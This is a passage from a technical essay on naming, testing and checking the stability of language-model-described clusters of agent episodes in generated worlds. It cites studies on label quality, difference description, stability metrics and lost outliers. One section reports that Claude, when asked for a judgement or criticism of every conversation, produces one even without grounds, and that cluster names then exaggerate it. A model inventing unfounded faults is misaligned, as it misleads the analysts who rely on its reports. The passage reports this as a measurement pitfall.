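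A cluster's most prominent members are a poor basis for naming it. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI models up to three kinds of information about each cluster of research papers: its 12 most distinctive terms, its three most common journals and the titles of three highly cited papers. More of the models' first attempts were too vague when they had only the titles. In one cancer-research cluster, cardiology terms were common throughout, but the most cited papers had none. A developer who described clusters from their highest-scoring episodes would risk the same mistake, since an episode can score well for an odd reason, as the one with the swapped awnings did.

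With video, the developer will probably have one model caption each episode and another summarise the captions, because the videos for 50 episodes, at 90,000 tokens each, would come to 4.5 million tokens. But the second model can use only what the captions mention.

### Merging the names

A thousand separately written descriptions will overlap. "Finding a stall in a market" and "Locating a vendor at a bazaar" may describe the same kind of episode, which k-means split into two clusters because the summaries used different words.

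Huang and He (2024), in *Text Clustering as Classification with LLMs*, use a language model instead of embeddings to both cluster and name texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo reads 15 texts at a time and proposes labels, merges similar labels, and then assigns every text to one. On a collection of user requests, 72% of the texts matched their true categories, compared with 73% when the model was given the true labels. On a collection of texts categorized by emotion, 32% matched, and the true labels raised this only to 39%. So most of the errors came from assigning texts to labels, and better labels would have helped little. However, the model was given a fifth of the true labels as examples, which someone mapping an unfamiliar generator would not have.

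Huang and He warn that a model may leave synonyms unmerged and misinterpret words with several meanings. For example, an agent "walking to the bank" could be in a city or beside a river. They suggest attaching an explanation to each label. Clio's prompt for merging duplicate categories lists only their names, so it may have the same weakness.

### Describing a difference

Some methods make the comparison the whole task. Given two sets of images, they produce a phrase that is true more often of one set than of the other. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, built the best-known one, VisDiff. It captions 20 random images from each set, and GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes differences. VisDiff repeats this with fresh samples, then checks every proposal against all the images in both sets. For a proposed phrase $y$ and sets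 $A$ and $B$, the basic score is

$$s_y = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} v(x,y) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} v(x,y)$$

where $v(x,y)$ measures how well image $x$ fits the phrase. If "a market in the rain" fits 80% of one set and 30% of the other, it scores 0.5. In its final form, VisDiff takes $v$ from CLIP's similarity between image and phrase, and reports how often a random image from $A$ beats a random image from $B$. A result of 0.5 then means no difference and 1 means perfect separation.

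GPT-4 works from only two samples of 20 images, and a difference between them may be due to chance. VisDiff therefore checks each proposed difference on the full sets and discards those that aren't statistically significant.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For 150 of these, they took pairs of phrases, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains, and collected 100 web images for each. GPT-4 marked VisDiff's answers, with half marks for partial matches:

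| Difficulty | Top answer | Best of top five |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 99% |
| Medium | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | 61% | 80% |

They also gave GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, all 40 pictures in one grid, without captions. It did better on the easy pairs (95%) and slightly worse on the hard ones (57%), perhaps because the grid shrank the details. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaced the simple captions with a fuller description of each set, organised as a graph. It beat VisDiff on five of the six scores in the table and tied on the sixth at 99%.

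Real image sets are rarely separated cleanly. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the images between the two sets in each hard pair, the score for the top answer fell modestly, from 63% to 49%.

The VisDiff paper also compared images from Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, which is close to what a developer of worlds might want. Both versions received the same prompts, and VisDiff proposed differences from one collection of prompts and checked them on another. It found, among other things, that version 2 made more images with "vibrant and contrasting colors" and more with frames or borders. The tendency to add borders was previously unknown. Version 2's average saturation was about 2% higher on the first collection and 5% higher on the second, so the colour difference was real but small, and the phrase alone might lead a reader to expect a much larger one.

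The task is still hard with newer models. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to driving data with open-weight models. They cut out each car or pedestrian and compared the cut-outs, because a whole street scene contains too many things. The top answer was right 73% of the time on web images and 56% of the time on real driving footage sorted by existing labels. Some of the groups in the driving footage are hard even for people to tell apart, such as parked cars and stopped cars with the driver inside.

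Accuracy held up until half the images in the sets were unrelated, then fell quickly. A rare difference is therefore likely to go unnamed, though it can matter a great deal. In one of the datasets, for example, only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances.

Truetsch and colleagues also tried skipping the check by having one model name and rank the differences in a single step, using up to 100 images from each set. When they shuffled the two sets together completely, so that no real difference remained, the model still named the original difference in 35% of cases. It apparently detected two kinds of image in the mixture and reported them as a difference between the sets. This is reason enough for a developer to keep the checking step.

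A practical trial compared pedestrians in Singapore with pedestrians in Boston and found outside support for all of the top eight answers, many of which concerned construction workers. Some of the eight barely separated the two sets of images, with scores of about 0.54. Some of the support was also indirect. The two cities' average temperatures make it plausible that people in Singapore wear more T-shirts, but they don't show that the people in these images did.

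For generated worlds, a developer could compare the market cluster with its neighbours, or a new version of the generator with the old one. Comparing still images would not reveal that events happened in a different order, and it would miss changes that cancel out. Suppose the developer crops out an image of every awning before and after the agent looks away. If half the awnings turn from green to red and the other half from red to green, both sets of images contain the same colours, and the method correctly finds no difference between the sets.

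### Does the description fit its members, and only them?

VisDiff's score is also a good test of an ordinary cluster description. Its two halves are the share of members that the description fits and the share of other episodes that it fits. With invented figures for the market cluster:

| Description | Fits members | Fits other episodes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent walks to a target | 98% | 85% | 13 points |
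| An agent looks for a named stall in a market | 88% | 1% | 87 points |
| An agent looks for a green awning in the rain | 6% | 0% | 6 points |

The top row would do better in a check of cluster members alone. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) reports a result of this kind, in which people looked at 500 posts from the social network Bluesky and judged that a model had given about 90% of them a suitable theme. This result is useful, but a vague theme suits many posts.

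A stricter test is to give a blind judge an episode that the describing model never saw, together with the descriptions of all the clusters, and ask it to pick the right cluster. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) did this with 64 clusters of text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a title, a description and membership rules for each cluster, using the texts nearest the centroid and counterexamples from neighbouring clusters. A model then placed new texts in the right cluster 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing.

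The descriptions carry a lot of information, yet the judge assigned almost half the texts to the wrong cluster. The score doesn't show why. A text may lie on an arbitrary border between two clusters, the description may be poor, or the judge may have made a mistake. A developer could partly separate these causes by counting how many of the wrong choices were neighbouring clusters. Confusing a wet market with a dry one is a much smaller error than confusing it with a canyon.

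Vague descriptions also distort this test, because episodes from any cluster can match them. The judge's instructions in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) include a warning not to simply choose the most generic cluster. Murray and colleagues deal with the problem earlier, during labeling. They embed each label and a summary of each cluster's features, and if a label is closer to another cluster's summary than to its own cluster's, they have the model write a new one.

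They also tested their finished labels with human annotators, who saw a cluster's main journals and papers and chose between four labels, three of them from random other clusters in the same field. With GPT-4's labels, the annotators chose correctly for 78% of the clusters in plant biology, 90% in artificial intelligence, 82% in cancer research and 82% in psychology. The figures for plain keyword lists were 70%, 92%, 90% and 94% respectively, so GPT-4's more readable labels were not clearly better for identifying a cluster.

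These scores probably overstate how well the labels fit. The three wrong labels were chosen at random, so they were often easy to rule out. The annotators also saw the same journals and papers that GPT-4 had used to write the label, and they were the paper's authors. When two of them labelled the same 50 plant biology clusters, they agreed on 38. With only 50 clusters per field, each score could easily be off by ten points.

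A fair version of this test for worlds would use new episodes and draw the wrong answers from neighbouring clusters. The judge should also look at the frames instead of the pipeline's summary. If the summary mistakenly describes an opening door as closing, a judge who reads it will agree with a description that contains the same mistake. Testing 20 episodes from each of 1,000 clusters would cost about \$450 in video tokens, on the assumptions used earlier.

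Another reason not to rely on planted faults alone is that results on synthetic data can look much too good. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) had models group and describe the errors in machine-written text, and compared the results with human annotators' work. For GPT-4o and Gemini, agreement on the descriptions was 0.62 to 0.71 on synthetic data but only 0.32 to 0.42 on real data. Agreement on the groups was 0.63 to 0.83 on synthetic data and 0.13 to 0.17 on real data, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

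### Naming a random pile

A model can also write a plausible description of a group that has nothing in common. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, tested for this by including randomly filled clusters. They used 38,639 Twitter biographies of people who had mentioned Donald Trump, and asked 39 reviewers to name and rate the clusters. The reviewers found the most frequent words of the random clusters about as coherent as those of the real ones. Since all the biographies came from people interested in politics, any handful of them looked like a political group.

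ChatGPT did the same naming task 39 times. It could answer "None", but it named all ten clusters made with a language model's embeddings, including one that nearly all the reviewers had left unnamed. Miller and Alexander attribute the difference to human bias and consider ChatGPT's name appropriate. They may be right, but a model that names every cluster would have produced the same result. ChatGPT's names for the random clusters were fairly consistent from run to run, though they also resembled one another more than the reviewers' names did.

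Miller and Alexander recommend always including random clusters, which takes a developer little effort. If most of a generator's worlds are city streets, a random group of episodes will get a sensible description about city streets. But that description will fit all the other episodes about as well, so its difference score will be near zero. A real cluster with a similar score deserves no more trust than the random one.

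### A question that demands a fault

So far the descriptions have mostly covered topics. Descriptions of what went wrong are less reliable, and in August 2026 Anthropic gave its outside research partners several warnings about them.

If a facet requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one, even with nothing to base it on. In Anthropic's example, the facet is the user's attitude to running, and Claude might decide that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes running because people read sitting down. Similarly, if a facet requires a criticism of every conversation, Claude will produce one, however small.

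The cluster description can then exaggerate the criticism. Legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without hedging may become "overconfidence". Anthropic traces this partly to Claude's tendency to name an issue and partly to the prompts. Tamkin and colleagues show that Clio's instructions for building the hierarchy describe names that clearly identify harmful behaviour as "slightly preferred". This helps a safety team that would rather see a false alarm than miss a real problem. But the descriptions tend to emphasise the most worrying members, so a typical member may be much milder than the name suggests.

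Clio's published accuracy doesn't settle whether the names fit. It misplaced about 3% of conversations, but that figure comes from facets about topics, and Anthropic warns against citing it for judgements of Claude's behaviour or a user's feelings. Wording is also a risk. Anthropic strongly suspected that the facet it removed from the Oxford group's results had produced misleading cluster descriptions.

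Researchers can test a judgement facet if they have something to compare it with. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how METR asked Claude to estimate how long coding tasks would take without AI. METR compared the estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. A developer of worlds could similarly check a facet about faults by having people watch a few hundred episodes.

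Suppose the developer asks "What is wrong with this world?" about a million episodes, of which 20,000 have a serious fault. The model has no way to answer "nothing", so it reports a fault in every episode. For a good market, it might report "repetitive brick textures" or "slightly flat lighting". Clustering then groups the answers into 1,000 kinds of fault, with titles such as "Severe rendering failures in market scenes". A reader would conclude that the generator is broken, although 98% of the answers describe worlds with nothing seriously wrong.

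Now the developer adds the answer "nothing notable". Suppose the model uses it for 95% of the sound worlds and still reports 70% of the faulty ones. The numbers become:

| | Model reports a fault | Model answers "nothing notable" |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty worlds | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| Sound worlds | 49,000 | 931,000 |

The developer can set aside the 937,000 episodes with nothing notable and cluster the other 63,000. This is a big improvement, but only 22% of the reported faults are real. If the model wrongly reported a fault in 1% of sound worlds instead of 5%, the share would rise to 59%. Filtering with a separate classifier before clustering, which Anthropic also suggests, could reduce the false alarms.

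The new answer, "nothing notable", also hides 6,000 faulty worlds. Vision-language models tend to describe the usual event, so they may choose this answer too often. The developer can estimate how many faults they miss by checking a random sample of the episodes given this label. With these figures, a sample of 500 would contain about three faulty episodes.

We still need to count how many members each remaining description fits. A cluster of 900 episodes might be titled "Objects vanish when the agent looks away" even though an awning changes shade in 870 of them and a stall disappears in only 30. Answering a yes-or-no facet, "Does any object disappear while out of view?", for each episode would show that the title fits about 3% of the cluster.

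## Would a second run produce the same clusters?

Suppose the developer runs the whole pipeline again on the same million episodes. The first map had a market cluster with 4,201 episodes. The closest cluster on the second map is "Locating a vendor at an outdoor market", with 3,400. Someone who compares only titles and sizes could conclude that markets have become a fifth less common, even though the generator hasn't changed.

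Some difference between runs is unavoidable. The developer needs to know how large it is, which step causes it, and which clusters come back every time.

### Varying one step at a time

Almost every step of the pipeline involves chance or an arbitrary choice. To find out how much each one matters, the developer can save the output of every step, change one thing, and rerun only what comes after it.

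| What varies | How to test it by itself |
|---|---|
| The sampled worlds | Generate episodes from a fresh sample of prompts, with the same models and settings |
| The agent's behaviour | Send the same agent into worlds from the same prompts again |
| The captions | Have the model caption the same frames again |
| The encoder | Embed the same frames or captions with a different encoder |
| The starting centroids | Rerun k-means on the saved embeddings from a new random start |
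| The number of clusters | Rerun k-means on the saved embeddings with 900 or 1,100 clusters instead of 1,000 |
| The wording of the descriptions | Keep the clusters and have the model describe them again |

The tests that reuse saved embeddings cost little. For new captions, a test on 10,000 episodes is enough and would cost about \$225 under the earlier assumptions.

The agent's behaviour is hard to isolate because the generator draws the world as the agent moves, so a different turn leads to a different street. The developer can at least check how often two episodes from the same prompt land in the same cluster. If they rarely do, the map mostly describes particular runs rather than what each prompt produces.

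If the worlds or the agent change, the two runs contain different episodes, so their clusters can't be compared directly. For k-means, *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes a simple solution, which is to assign each new item to the nearest existing centroid. If the developer assigns each run's episodes to the other run's centroids, every episode has a cluster in both groupings.

Testing one change at a time can miss interactions between changes. For example, new captions might alter the clusters much more when the starting centroids also change. So the developer should also repeat the whole pipeline at least once.

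### Measuring agreement with pairs

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 17 in one run may be cluster 803 in the next. The **adjusted Rand index** avoids this problem by comparing how the two runs group pairs of episodes. Two episodes that share a cluster in the first run should also share one in the second.

Let $S$ be the number of pairs that share a cluster in both runs, $P_1$ and $P_2$ the numbers that share one in the first and second run, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Then

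$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_1 + P_2) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{P_1 P_2}{N}$$

where $E$ is the value of $S$ we would expect from random groupings with the same cluster sizes. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

For the six episodes from the k-means example, the first run produces the clusters {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}. In the second run, C moves to the other cluster, which gives {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}.

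1. Six episodes make 15 pairs, so $N$ is 15.
2. Each cluster of three contains three pairs, so $P_1$ is 6.
3. The cluster of two contains one pair and the cluster of four contains six, so $P_2$ is 7.
4. Four pairs are together both times (AB, DE, DF and EF), so $S$ is 4.
5. $E$ is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and the index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32.

Moving one episode lowers the score this much because there are only six. Without the adjustment for chance, the score would rise to 67%, since the two runs treat 10 of the 15 pairs alike. But random groupings of these sizes would already agree on 51%.

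The index depends little on small clusters. The market cluster contains 8.8 million pairs, while a cluster of nine episodes in which the floor disappears contains 36. If the second run scattered those nine episodes across the map, the index would hardly change.

### Does this particular cluster come back?

The statistician Christian Hennig developed a way to score each cluster separately. R Documentation's *clusterboot* page describes his software for it, which works as follows:

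1. Cluster the original data.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data at random, with replacement. Some episodes appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all.
3. Cluster the new sample.
4. For each original cluster, keep only the members that were in the sample, and find the new cluster that resembles them most.
5. Repeat this about 100 times and average the similarities.

Step 4 uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of episodes in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them:

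$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In the six-episode example, the cluster {A, B, C} best matches {A, B}, with a similarity of 2/3, and {D, E, F} best matches {C, D, E, F}, with a similarity of 3/4.

Under Hennig's guidelines, a cluster is highly stable if its average similarity is 0.85 or more, and a valid, stable cluster should reach at least 0.75. An average between 0.6 and 0.75 may indicate a real pattern, but which items belong to it is very doubtful. Clusters below 0.6 shouldn't be trusted. A cluster counts as dissolved in a single repetition if its similarity there is 0.5 or less.

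This test does detect the loss of a small cluster. If k-means absorbs the nine floorless episodes into a cluster with 4,201 others, the similarity between the old cluster and the new one is 9/4,210, or about 0.002. The developer could print each cluster's score beside its description so readers know which ones to rely on.

The software can also cluster random halves of the data, or replace some points with noise. Von Luxburg points out that too small a change makes every clustering look stable, while too large a change destroys the structure the developer is looking for.

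Clustering tends to become less stable as the number of clusters grows, even when the data has no groups, so the developer needs a baseline. Von Luxburg describes one that shuffles each dimension of the embeddings separately, so that the first number in a vector comes from one episode and the second from another. If the real map is no more stable than a map of the shuffled vectors, its stability is not evidence of structure.

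### About 0.72 between runs

Egger (2026) reports in *TriTopic* that standard topic-modelling pipelines, which sort texts by subject, often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs. On a map with 1,000 clusters of equal size, an index of 0.72 would mean that each cluster kept roughly 85% of its episodes and lost the rest to other clusters. The market cluster would lose about 630 episodes and gain a similar number.

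*One note in three* (2026) found nearly the same figure when it grouped findings about notes written by AI medical scribes. It ran UMAP three times, changing only the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices). The runs produced 17, 20 and 21 clusters, with an average index of 0.73.

Changing the settings had a bigger effect. Across 24 combinations of three settings, the number of clusters ranged from 17 to 54, and a group of 111 findings about allergies and medication stayed whole in only one combination. The finer settings mostly split the same material into smaller clusters without rearranging it, which is less serious because a hierarchy can merge them again.

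The same happens with images. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) embedded screenshots of 73 homepages with DINOv3, a later version of the image encoder discussed earlier. It tried 60 settings of UMAP and HDBSCAN and got from 3 to 12 clusters. It also warns that the exact clusters can change between versions of the software library, even with the same seed.

However, both studies used UMAP before clustering, and UMAP adds its own randomness. It picks random pairs of points to push apart and moves them immediately, so each move depends on the ones before it. In *ibUMAP*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) traced changes in HDBSCAN's clusters to the resulting differences in layout. Their version of UMAP calculates all the forces before moving any point, which makes layouts more repeatable but preserves neighbourhoods slightly less well.

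Clio runs k-means on the full vectors, so this source of variation doesn't affect its clusters, and 0.72 may be too pessimistic for a similar pipeline. But recaptioning the episodes adds variation that changing the seed doesn't. No published figure covers the whole process from frames to clusters.

Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable but hides how much the result may depend on that seed. *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS* (2026) handles this better by running its ten best settings with six seeds each and reporting the range of results. It then chose a seed with a score near the median, to avoid picking the most flattering one. Mucha's *Assessment of Stability in Partitional Clustering Using Resampling Techniques* also looks at variation, using resampling to estimate the whole spread of the adjusted Rand and Jaccard indices for k-means.

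### When a language model does the grouping

Some pipelines skip k-means and have a language model sort the items. *AgentGrad* (2026) had a model group two sets of written notes on improving AI agents, five times each. The adjusted Rand index between runs was 0.52 for one set and 0.41 for the other. Both values are well above chance but lower than those for topic pipelines, which were measured on different data.

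The most detailed test is *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026). They gave language models a fixed set of customer-support feedback and asked for the top five reasons customers write in, the top three pain points and the top feature requests. They asked each question ten times and measured how much the list of themes changed from run to run.

Two runs may use different words for the same theme, so they embedded the theme names and matched those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.82, each with at most one partner. The **churn** between two lists is

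$$d = 1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2}$$

where $M$ is the number of matched themes and $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the lengths of the lists. Two lists of five with three themes in common have a churn of 0.4.

They first screened eight frontier models on 100 records. Average churn ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so even the most stable model changed more than half of its themes between runs.

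They then compared three methods using one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the same 1,000 records. In the first, the model read all the records at once. In the second, it read ten batches of 100 separately and then merged the results. In the third, each record was already labelled, and an agent looked up themes in a **fixed taxonomy**, a list of categories set in advance and kept between runs.

| Method | Churn | Average difference in counts for matched themes |
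|---|---|---|
| All records at once | 0.77 | 24% |
| Batches, then a merge | 0.84 | 25% |
| Fixed taxonomy | 0.10 | 0% |

At a churn of 0.77, two lists of five themes share only a little more than one theme on average. Even when a theme reappeared, its count differed by about a quarter.

These numbers probably overstate how much the model's understanding of the records changed. The lists are short, so a theme that slips from fifth place to sixth counts as having disappeared. Churn also depends heavily on the matching rule. In a separate test with Claude Fable 5 on 100 records, it was 0.55 with the standard rule, 0.36 with a looser one and 0.81 with a stricter one. But the fixed taxonomy was far more stable under every rule.

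The taxonomy's advantage comes partly from the system having labelled every record before anyone asked a question, so each run counted the same stored labels. Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the taxonomy could bring the instability back. They didn't test how similar two taxonomies built from the same records would be.

The study also used neither k-means nor video, so its figures don't apply directly to clusters of episodes. They are more relevant to the upper levels of a Clio-style map, where a model proposes and merges categories much as in the batch method. Two runs could therefore start from similar small clusters and produce quite different top-level headings.

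Each answer could cite up to five records per theme as examples, and these changed about as much with a fixed taxonomy as without one. A reader who opens five episodes from a cluster may likewise get a different impression each time, even if the cluster stays the same.

### What cluster sizes can and can't measure

Anthropic says that two runs of its Insights tool on the same data will produce different clusters. It also warns that differences in cluster size may reflect randomness in the model's output rather than how common something is. K-means can split one topic across several clusters because of differences in wording, and it can also combine several small topics into one cluster.

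The earlier figure of 0.42% for markets is therefore only the share of episodes in one cluster in one run, and some market episodes may be in neighboring clusters. To measure how common markets are, the developer should count the answers to a yes-or-no facet, as Anthropic recommends. The count can still be wrong if the model misreads the frames, but it doesn't depend on the k-means cluster boundaries.

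Each item also gets only one cluster. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. In an hour-long episode, an agent might cross a market, climb a tower and repair a boat, but the episode would still appear in only one cluster.

Sizes are more reliable for broad groups. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used Clio to study what work people do with Claude. They had Claude match individual conversations to tasks in a US government database of nearly 20,000 work tasks. As a check, they clustered about 2.8 million conversations and matched whole clusters to the same tasks. They compared how common each task, occupation and broad occupational category appeared under the two methods.

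| Level | Lowest correlation of sizes | Lowest correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Broad occupational categories | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Occupations | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Individual tasks | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The broad picture held across both methods even though they used different samples and partly different rules about which conversations to include. This is good evidence that a map can be reliable at its top level while its details are uncertain. For example, when an episode moves from a cluster of market walks to one of street walks, the share of outdoor navigation stays the same.

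The check did not test repeated clustering, though. Both methods used Claude and the same list of tasks, so they could share mistakes. The broad categories also came from the government database. If a model creates new top-level headings in each run, as Clio's does, the developer has no fixed categories for comparing the totals.

### A map can be stable and wrong

If the encoder is very sensitive to lighting, k-means with two clusters may separate day from night on every run, with an adjusted Rand index near 1. The map is then repeatable but useless to a developer who wants to know what the agents are learning to do.

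In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between agreement between runs and accuracy for latent Dirichlet allocation, an older topic model that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. They generated 50 collections of 1,000 artificial documents from ten known topics and fitted the model to each collection 50 times, so they could compare the fitted topics with one another and with the true ones.

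In most cases, the fitted topics from different runs resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics. The exception was a set of topics that shared no words. In that case, each fitted topic's ten most likely words matched the true ones at least as well as they matched those from other runs, though the full set of probabilities was still wrong. Generated worlds are probably more like the topics that shared words, for which agreement between runs was a poor guide to accuracy.

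K-means can make the same mistake every time. For example, if equal numbers of markets, streets and canyons lie at 0, 2 and 10 on a line, k-means with two clusters will group markets and streets around 1 and leave canyons at 10, whichever two of the three positions it starts from. The result is stable even though it merges two of the three kinds of world.

Von Luxburg explains this in general terms, using an idealized k-means that always finds the grouping with the lowest $J$, the total squared distance to the centroids. If only one grouping has the lowest $J$, the results from different samples become more alike as the samples grow, whether or not the number of clusters is right. The results stay unstable only if several groupings tie for the lowest $J$. That would happen if the streets were at 5 instead of 2, because joining them to the markets or to the canyons would give the same $J$.

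Because real k-means doesn't always find the best grouping, von Luxburg distinguishes two kinds of instability:

- **Jittering** means that the borders shift slightly because each sample puts the centroids in slightly different places. Many items change sides if the border runs through a crowded region, and few if it runs through a gap.
- **Jumping** means that a different starting point leads to an entirely different grouping. With two well-separated groups and three centroids, k-means splits the first group about half the time and the second group the other half.

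Von Luxburg suspects that jumping usually matters more. The developer can tell the two apart by checking which episodes moved. If they were all near a cluster border, the descriptions will probably stay much the same. If whole clusters merged or split, the reader gets a different account of what the generator makes.

Some researchers choose the number of clusters that gives the most stable result, and there is limited theoretical support for this. With too many clusters, k-means has to split real groups, so the results tend to be unstable. But this argument works only for around ten well-separated groups. Von Luxburg calls the question of whether a dataset has 100 or 105 clusters "pretty useless". For a map with 1,000 clusters, stability is better used to decide which clusters to trust.

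Instability is therefore more informative than stability. There is good reason to doubt a cluster that disappears when k-means starts from different centroids. Even if a cluster comes back every time, the developer has to watch some episodes to check that its description is true.

### Comparing two versions of a generator

Clustering the outputs of two generator versions separately is a poor way to find out what changed between them, because the two maps would differ even if the generators were identical.

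A better way is to keep the old caption model, prompts, encoder and centroids fixed, and run the same agent in worlds that the new version makes from the same text prompts. The developer assigns each new episode to the nearest old centroid, compares each cluster's share of episodes between the two versions, and counts the episodes that are far from every centroid.

To decide what counts as far, the developer can set a cutoff that 1% of the old version's episodes exceed. It also helps to run the old version a second time, to see how much the shares change by chance. With invented figures for a million episodes per run, the result might be:

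| | Old version | Old version again | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a named stall in a market | 0.42% | 0.43% | 0.61% |
| Walking down a city street | 3.10% | 3.08% | 2.40% |
| Beyond the cutoff | 1.00% | 1.02% | 4.00% |

The two runs of the old version are nearly the same, so the changes in the last column are not due to chance. About 40,000 new episodes lie beyond the cutoff, compared with 10,000 before. The developer can cluster these separately and have a model describe them, which might show that the new version has started making underwater worlds.

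The new version may also just look different. If it draws everything in richer colours, all the embeddings can shift, and ordinary streets may cross a border or the cutoff. One check is to subtract the old version's embedding from the new version's for pairs of episodes made from the same prompt. If most of the differences point in the same direction, a general change of style is a likely cause. Another check is to repeat the comparison with embedded captions, which contain less about colour.

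Handa and colleagues used one fixed list of tasks to compare two Claude models. People used Claude 3.5 Sonnet more for coding, and Claude 3 Opus more for creative and educational work. The fixed list makes each task's share of use comparable between the models, but those shares reflect which model people chose for which task. The developer of a world generator can give two versions the same prompts, so users' choices can't distort the comparison.

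### The price of fixed categories

Frozen centroids are a kind of fixed taxonomy, and they share its main weakness: new kinds of world end up in old categories. Every episode has a nearest centroid, however far away it is. Without a distance cutoff, an episode set in an underwater market might add to the count for "Finding a named stall in a market", and readers of the map wouldn't learn that some of the markets are underwater.

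Handa and colleagues recognise the same problem. The government's list is static, so it can't include new tasks that AI might create. Narrow categories were also harder to assign correctly. When the researchers checked 150 conversations by hand, Claude had chosen an acceptable category for 95% at the top level of the list, but only 86% at the level of individual tasks.

An "other" category helps only if the pipeline uses it consistently. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) tested this with a system of language-model agents that sorts texts and can leave out those that don't belong anywhere. One dataset contained 1,000 user requests that fit none of the known categories. The system put 711 of them into ordinary clusters in one run and 109 in another, the largest difference between runs in the paper. A fixed distance cutoff is cruder than a model's judgement, but it gives the same result each time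 for the same embedding.

The developer can also cluster both versions' episodes together and compare how many from each version are in each cluster. The METR study of Claude usage similarly used a single sample of conversations from before and after a new model's release. Joint clustering means new kinds of world can form their own clusters, and both versions share the same cluster borders. But the map changes with every release, so the developer can't follow one cluster over several years.

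The developer can use a frozen map to follow trends and a fresh one to find new categories. When the frozen map becomes too outdated, the developer can run the old and new maps once on the same episodes to see how their categories correspond.

Neither map will reliably catch a new fault in a familiar place, such as market awnings that change colour more often.

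## What falls between the clusters or disappears inside them?

A k-means map places every one of the million episodes in a cluster, but the reader sees only 1,000 descriptions. An episode can be missing from those descriptions if it belongs to two kinds of world, resembles no other episode, belongs to a group too small for its own cluster, or has a fault that its embedding doesn't reflect.

### Four ways to lose an episode

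Suppose an agent spends half of an hour-long episode in a kitchen and half in a flooded cellar. If kitchens have embeddings near (4, 0) and flooded cellars near (0, 4), the episode's average embedding is about (2, 2). If corridors lie near (2.5, 2.5), k-means puts the episode with the corridors, although the agent never entered one. Mixed episodes like this probably won't be unusual. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, and the share could easily be higher among hour-long episodes.

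Suppose the generator draws a single kitchen upside down. K-means has to assign it to a cluster, probably the one with the ordinary kitchens, and the cluster description won't mention it. HDBSCAN can label it as noise and leave it unclustered. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) chose HDBSCAN for chatbot conversations partly because k-means often forced them into clusters that fitted badly.

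A developer could watch the episodes labelled as noise, but there may be far too many. In some tests in *German Text Embedding Clustering Benchmark* (2024), HDBSCAN labelled more than 30% of the texts as noise. *Discovering key topics from short, real-world medical inquiries via natural language processing* (2020) reports that HDBSCAN set aside 30 to 60% of the inquiries. Even 30% of a million three-minute episodes is 15,000 hours of video.

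Researchers therefore try to shrink the noise group. The medical project switched to soft HDBSCAN, which gives the probability that an item belongs to each cluster, and set a threshold that left about 10% of items as outliers. *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) assigns every noise item to a cluster using its nearest neighbours. Arcan (2026), in *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents*, penalises noise when choosing HDBSCAN's settings. These methods are sensible for a catalogue of documents, but for a developer looking for strange worlds, the noise group they shrink is the most useful list the algorithm produces.

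Other groups disappear because they are smaller than the minimum cluster size. A minimum of ten, for example, would remove the nine floorless episodes from the map. Anthropic's tool also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so one published cluster can combine unrelated activities. To protect privacy, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies. *Dynamic Cluster Analysis to Detect and Track Novelty in Network Telescopes* (2024) explains that HDBSCAN treats a dense group below its minimum size as noise.

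Even without size limits, k-means favours large groups. Take a cluster of 1,000 kitchens, half by day and half by night, with each half's average at a distance $\delta$ from the centroid. Splitting day from night lowers the total squared distance $J$ by $1000\,\delta^2$. Suppose 10 of the kitchens have a fault, and their average is at a distance $D$ from the average of the other 990. Giving the faulty kitchens their own cluster lowers $J$ by

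$$\frac{10 \times 990}{1000}\,D^2 = 9.9\,D^2$$

If k-means has one extra centroid, using it to separate day from night reduces the clustering error more than using it to isolate the fault, unless the fault shifts the embedding by a distance $D$ more than about ten times the shift $\delta$ caused by time of day.

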